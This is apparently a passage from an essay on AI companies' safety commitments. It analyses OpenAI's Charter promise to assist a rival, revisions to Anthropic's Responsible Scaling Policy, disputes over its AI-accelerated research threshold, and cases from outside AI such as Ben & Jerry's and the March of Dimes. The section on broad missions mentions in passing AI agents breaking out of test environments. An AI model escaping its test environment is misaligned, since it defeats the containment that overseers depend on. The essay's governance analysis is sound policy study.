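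- **Fixed rule:** "We will wait 180 days after training a model before we release it."

Anyone with access to the training records could prove a breach of the fixed rule, while a critic could rarely prove that the aim had been breached. But the fixed rule fits the danger worst, because it delays harmless models and allows dangerous ones to be released after six months.

The test could realistically become obsolete. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities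 that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Or suppose that a rival releases an equally capable model first, without safeguards, and customers start moving to it.

| Wording | The test becomes obsolete | A rival releases first |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Managers choose another test, or none | Managers can argue that their own release adds little danger |
| Outside judgement | The panel can demand better evidence, if it has the access and expertise | The panel has to decide whether "acceptably safe" takes the rival's model into account |
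| Test trigger | The company has to restrict harmless models, or may release dangerous ones that score low | The promise still applies, even if keeping it no longer protects anyone |
| Fixed rule | No effect | The company loses up to six months of sales, perhaps for little benefit |

The argument that releasing an unguarded model adds little danger is sometimes correct. If a terrorist needs only one such model, the first release creates most of the danger. But a company can make the same argument before anyone has released one. If three companies each expect another to go first, all three can justify releasing by saying the danger was coming anyway.

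A company could reduce both problems by combining the wordings. It could keep the test trigger, but require the panel's approval for every release once the panel finds that the test no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones. It could also state in advance what evidence about a rival's model would allow it to relax the promise, and let the panel judge that evidence. The combined promise would be longer and slower to apply, but managers could not escape it just by saying the test was old.

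### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first, and to start assisting it, but the promise seems to lack a definite test for when it takes effect. OpenAI describes the two-year threshold only as typical and leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements".

Events in late 2026 show how hard the promise would be to apply. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) covered METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounded, a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

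Someone who took that extrapolation at face value could tell OpenAI that it was time to help Anthropic. OpenAI could answer that a naive extrapolation is not a forecast, that it was just as close to AGI, or that Anthropic did not share the right values. It could also point out that the condition is described only as a typical one. Some of these answers might be good, but in each case OpenAI would be judging whether its own promise applied.

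Even if OpenAI agreed that the time had come, the two companies would still have to settle who paid, who owned the results and what happened to OpenAI's investors. They would be negotiating when the investors had the most to lose. OpenAI could make the promise firmer now by naming an outside body to estimate how close each project is, or by publishing a draft agreement.

According to Not For Private Gain, the promise survived OpenAI's 2025 restructuring along with the rest of the Charter. Unlike the limit on investors' profits, it had not obstructed a deal. OpenAI can also give the promise less attention without changing it. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise, 2026) describes Altman's April 2026 principles as increasingly about the present rather than a future AGI.

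### Eight revisions at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The original version, from September 2023, required Anthropic to add matching safeguards if tests showed that a model had reached a certain level of ability. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures cannot keep up.

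Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a log of its revisions. The table lists the changes that most affect how specific the policy is.

| Date | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Replaced tests named in advance with a general duty to show that models are far enough below each threshold |
| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time its models reached the current one |
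| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves its security must be able to stop |
| February 2026 | Removed the commitment to pause, and separated its own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry |
| April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| July 2026 | Clarified that steady progress does not meet the threshold for AI-accelerated research, even if progress would be much slower without AI |

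Anthropic had practical reasons for many of these changes. In 2024 it explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. It had also found that assessing models every three months made teams run frequent tests instead of improving the tests. One would expect rules to cause such problems in a field that changes quickly.

Other revisions are harder to judge. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its security standard in the same month that it first applied the standard to a model. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, not the few employees able to steal one. That may be right, but when a company relaxes a requirement just as it has to meet it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is fixing a flawed requirement or avoiding a difficult one.

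In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the February 2026 version the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic explained that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest safeguards alone. It could have defined those safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition".

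Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, which warned people to expect changes. But if Anthropic meant to pause only when its rivals did too, it could have written that condition into the first version.

Anthropic's current policy includes conditions that depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

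Neither condition covers a close race against a careless rival, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" a pause. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic supported one only if several leading developers in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms. Its argument against pausing alone may be sound, but it leaves Anthropic's commitment to delay weakest in the situation the public has most reason to fear.

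### When is progress twice as fast?

The policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research shows how much work a precise definition can take. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as before AI contributed much to research, as long as automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration seems likely.

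Progress is twice as fast if one year brings as much as two years would have brought before. If models normally gain a factor of 9 each year from better software and more computing power, the threshold is a factor of 81, because each year's gain multiplies the last. Doubling 9 to get 18 would make the threshold far too low.

Anthropic also had to choose what to measure. Cotra estimates that for AI to double overall progress, software would have to improve two to three times as fast, because computing power contributes the rest. Software research takes computing power for experiments as well as labour, so researchers' work would have to speed up by roughly the square of that factor, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so she puts the speed-up needed by now at perhaps ten times. A company that set its threshold at doubling its researchers' productivity would cross it much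 earlier than one that set it at doubling overall progress.

In August 2026, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company said it was plausible that it had exceeded that factor. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. When the evidence is uncertain, the difference between 1.97 and 2 means almost nothing, but it can determine which side of a threshold a company is on.

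METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In its separate assessment of research at Anthropic in October, METR wrote that much of the evidence it was not allowed to publish had several plausible interpretations, and that both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

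In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on expected progress rather than progress it had observed from current models.

The word "expect" therefore mattered, because a threshold that counted only observed progress would have let Anthropic wait for more evidence, perhaps until it was too late to prepare. But a forecast is easier to slant than a measurement, and Anthropic makes the forecast itself. If METR is right about July, the company took up to four months to acknowledge what had happened.

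Crossing the threshold also places few new demands on Anthropic. It now has to get an outside review of any risk report covering such models if it removes important information from the public version. It doesn't have to pause unless one of the conditions about rivals applies. This may have made the announcement easier. If crossing the threshold had meant stopping work days before a stock market debut, managers would have had a strong reason to treat 1.97 as below the threshold of 2.

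### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

When Unilever bought the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the two companies wrote Ben & Jerry's social mission into the contract. The contract called for measures of the company's social performance and continued donations to its charitable foundation. It also created an independent board, which chose most of its own members and had primary responsibility for the social mission and the brand's integrity. Unilever kept control of finances and operations.

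The arrangement lasted two decades before it led to a lawsuit. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied Palestinian territory. The next year, Unilever sold the brand's Israeli business to a local licensee, who could keep selling there. The independent board sued, arguing that the sale overrode a decision about the social mission, while Unilever regarded it as a decision about operations.

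Both descriptions were accurate, and the contract did not specify which took priority when a decision involved both. In August 2022, a federal judge in New York refused to block the sale because the board had not shown that the sale would cause irreparable harm. The two sides settled that December, so the court never decided which side was right.

The board sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of stopping Ben & Jerry's from speaking out about the war in Gaza. It later alleged that Unilever had removed the company's chief executive without the consultation required by the contract. A court can decide the consultation claim fairly easily by establishing who consulted whom and when, but it would have more trouble deciding whether a statement about Gaza advanced the social mission.

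The contract gave the board the right to sue to protect the mission, a right that most public benefit corporations give only to stockholders. But it could not guarantee who would sit on the board. In December 2025, the brand's new owner, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, introduced a nine-year limit on directors' terms. Such limits are common and often sensible, but this one also removed the board's long-serving chair, one of the owner's most prominent critics.

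### The case for a broad mission

Franklin D. Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. The charity, better known as the March of Dimes, paid for the research behind Jonas Salk's vaccine, which the US government licensed in 1955. American polio cases fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957. The foundation had nearly achieved its goal, but it still had money, scientific contacts and a national network of volunteers. In 1958 it turned to birth defects, and later to premature birth.

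Defenders of broad missions can point out that closing the foundation in 1958 would have wasted all of this. The sociologist David Sills, who studied its volunteers in the 1950s, called it a succession of goals when an organisation takes up a new goal after reaching its old one, and distinguished this from the displacement of a goal it has not reached. A sceptic might reply that the foundation took up a new cause to keep itself alive, and that donors could have supported a new charity instead.

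However, the foundation's original mission was narrow enough that everyone could see when it had nearly succeeded, and the foundation then changed its goal openly. If the founders had promised only to improve health, nobody could have told when polio stopped being the priority. The foundation's history is therefore better evidence for giving an organisation a way to amend its mission than for writing a vague one.

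A better argument for breadth is that nobody yet knows what benefiting humanity requires. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) call the public interest "open-textured", meaning it has no universal definition and depends on the situation. They think its meaning should stay open to revision, especially for general-purpose AI, because new uses and side effects keep appearing. A mission that AI companies fixed in 2018 might have given little guidance on agents that break out of test environments.

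Cohen and Suzor argue that if people can't agree on what the public interest requires, it matters more who decides, how people can challenge the decision, and who has to account for it. They do not conclude that companies should interpret the public interest for themselves.

### Fixing who decides

A company can apply this by keeping its goal broad and its procedure precise. A charter could require an outside panel to examine every major release, with 30 days and full access to do so, and require that the panel's opinion be published even if the company dislikes it. None of this requires a definition of "benefit", and a court could easily tell if the company had skipped a step.

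Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) suggest in *How to design an AI ethics board* that a board could interpret a company's vague principles case by case. For example, it could rule that releasing an easily misused model would violate Google's principle "be socially beneficial". Over time, its rulings would make the principle more specific, much as court decisions do for a legal standard. Schuett et al. expect the rulings to reduce risk more if they are binding and the principles are public.

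Two earlier boards had no such protection. Google closed an outside advisory council on AI a week after announcing it, following protests about some of its members. The police equipment maker Axon had an ethics board for three years, until the company announced plans for drones with tasers in schools without consulting the board. Nine of the 11 members resigned. Resigning publicly was probably more useful than objecting privately, but the board had no power to stop the plan.

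Anthropic's policy now includes procedural commitments. Organisations that review its risk reports must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and should not get all their income from companies like it. At least 200 employees must receive the full version of each report, so they can object if the public version is misleading. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

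In one of these reviews, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI-accelerated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey whose sample was too small and whose questions were not detailed enough. An outsider who knew only that Anthropic had judged the risk acceptable could not have found that weakness.

### Does procedure only move the discretion?

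The main objection to procedural commitments is that someone still has to decide what is safe or beneficial. If the company chooses the panel, controls what it sees and can ignore its advice, the procedure may only make the company's own decision look more respectable. Cohen and Suzor make a similar point about public consultations, like the one in which Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for Claude. A company running a consultation can leave out the questions that threaten its business, such as whether to release a product at all.

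METR's work at Anthropic gives this objection some support. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But Anthropic heavily redacted METR's later assessment of AI-accelerated research. Anthropic could permit full disclosure in October and prevent it in November, and it may have had good reasons both times.

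A procedure can be worthwhile even if it only moves discretion to different people. Panel members who own no shares may make mistakes about biology, but the prospect of a higher share price won't bias them. The panel also has to explain its decisions, which gives critics something specific to dispute. The benefit depends on how much the panel's interests differ from those of the previous judges, so a panel of the company's former executives would add little.

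Who can change the procedure also matters. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose revisions to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company has to publish a revision no later than the day it takes effect, so critics may first read about a weaker safeguard when it is already in force. Anthropic could require the Trust's consent for any change that weakens a safeguard, and publish the change 90 days before it takes effect. Changes that tighten the policy could still take effect at once. The waiting period would be a fixed rule that anyone could easily check, and it would not require Anthropic to know what a safe model will look like in 2030.
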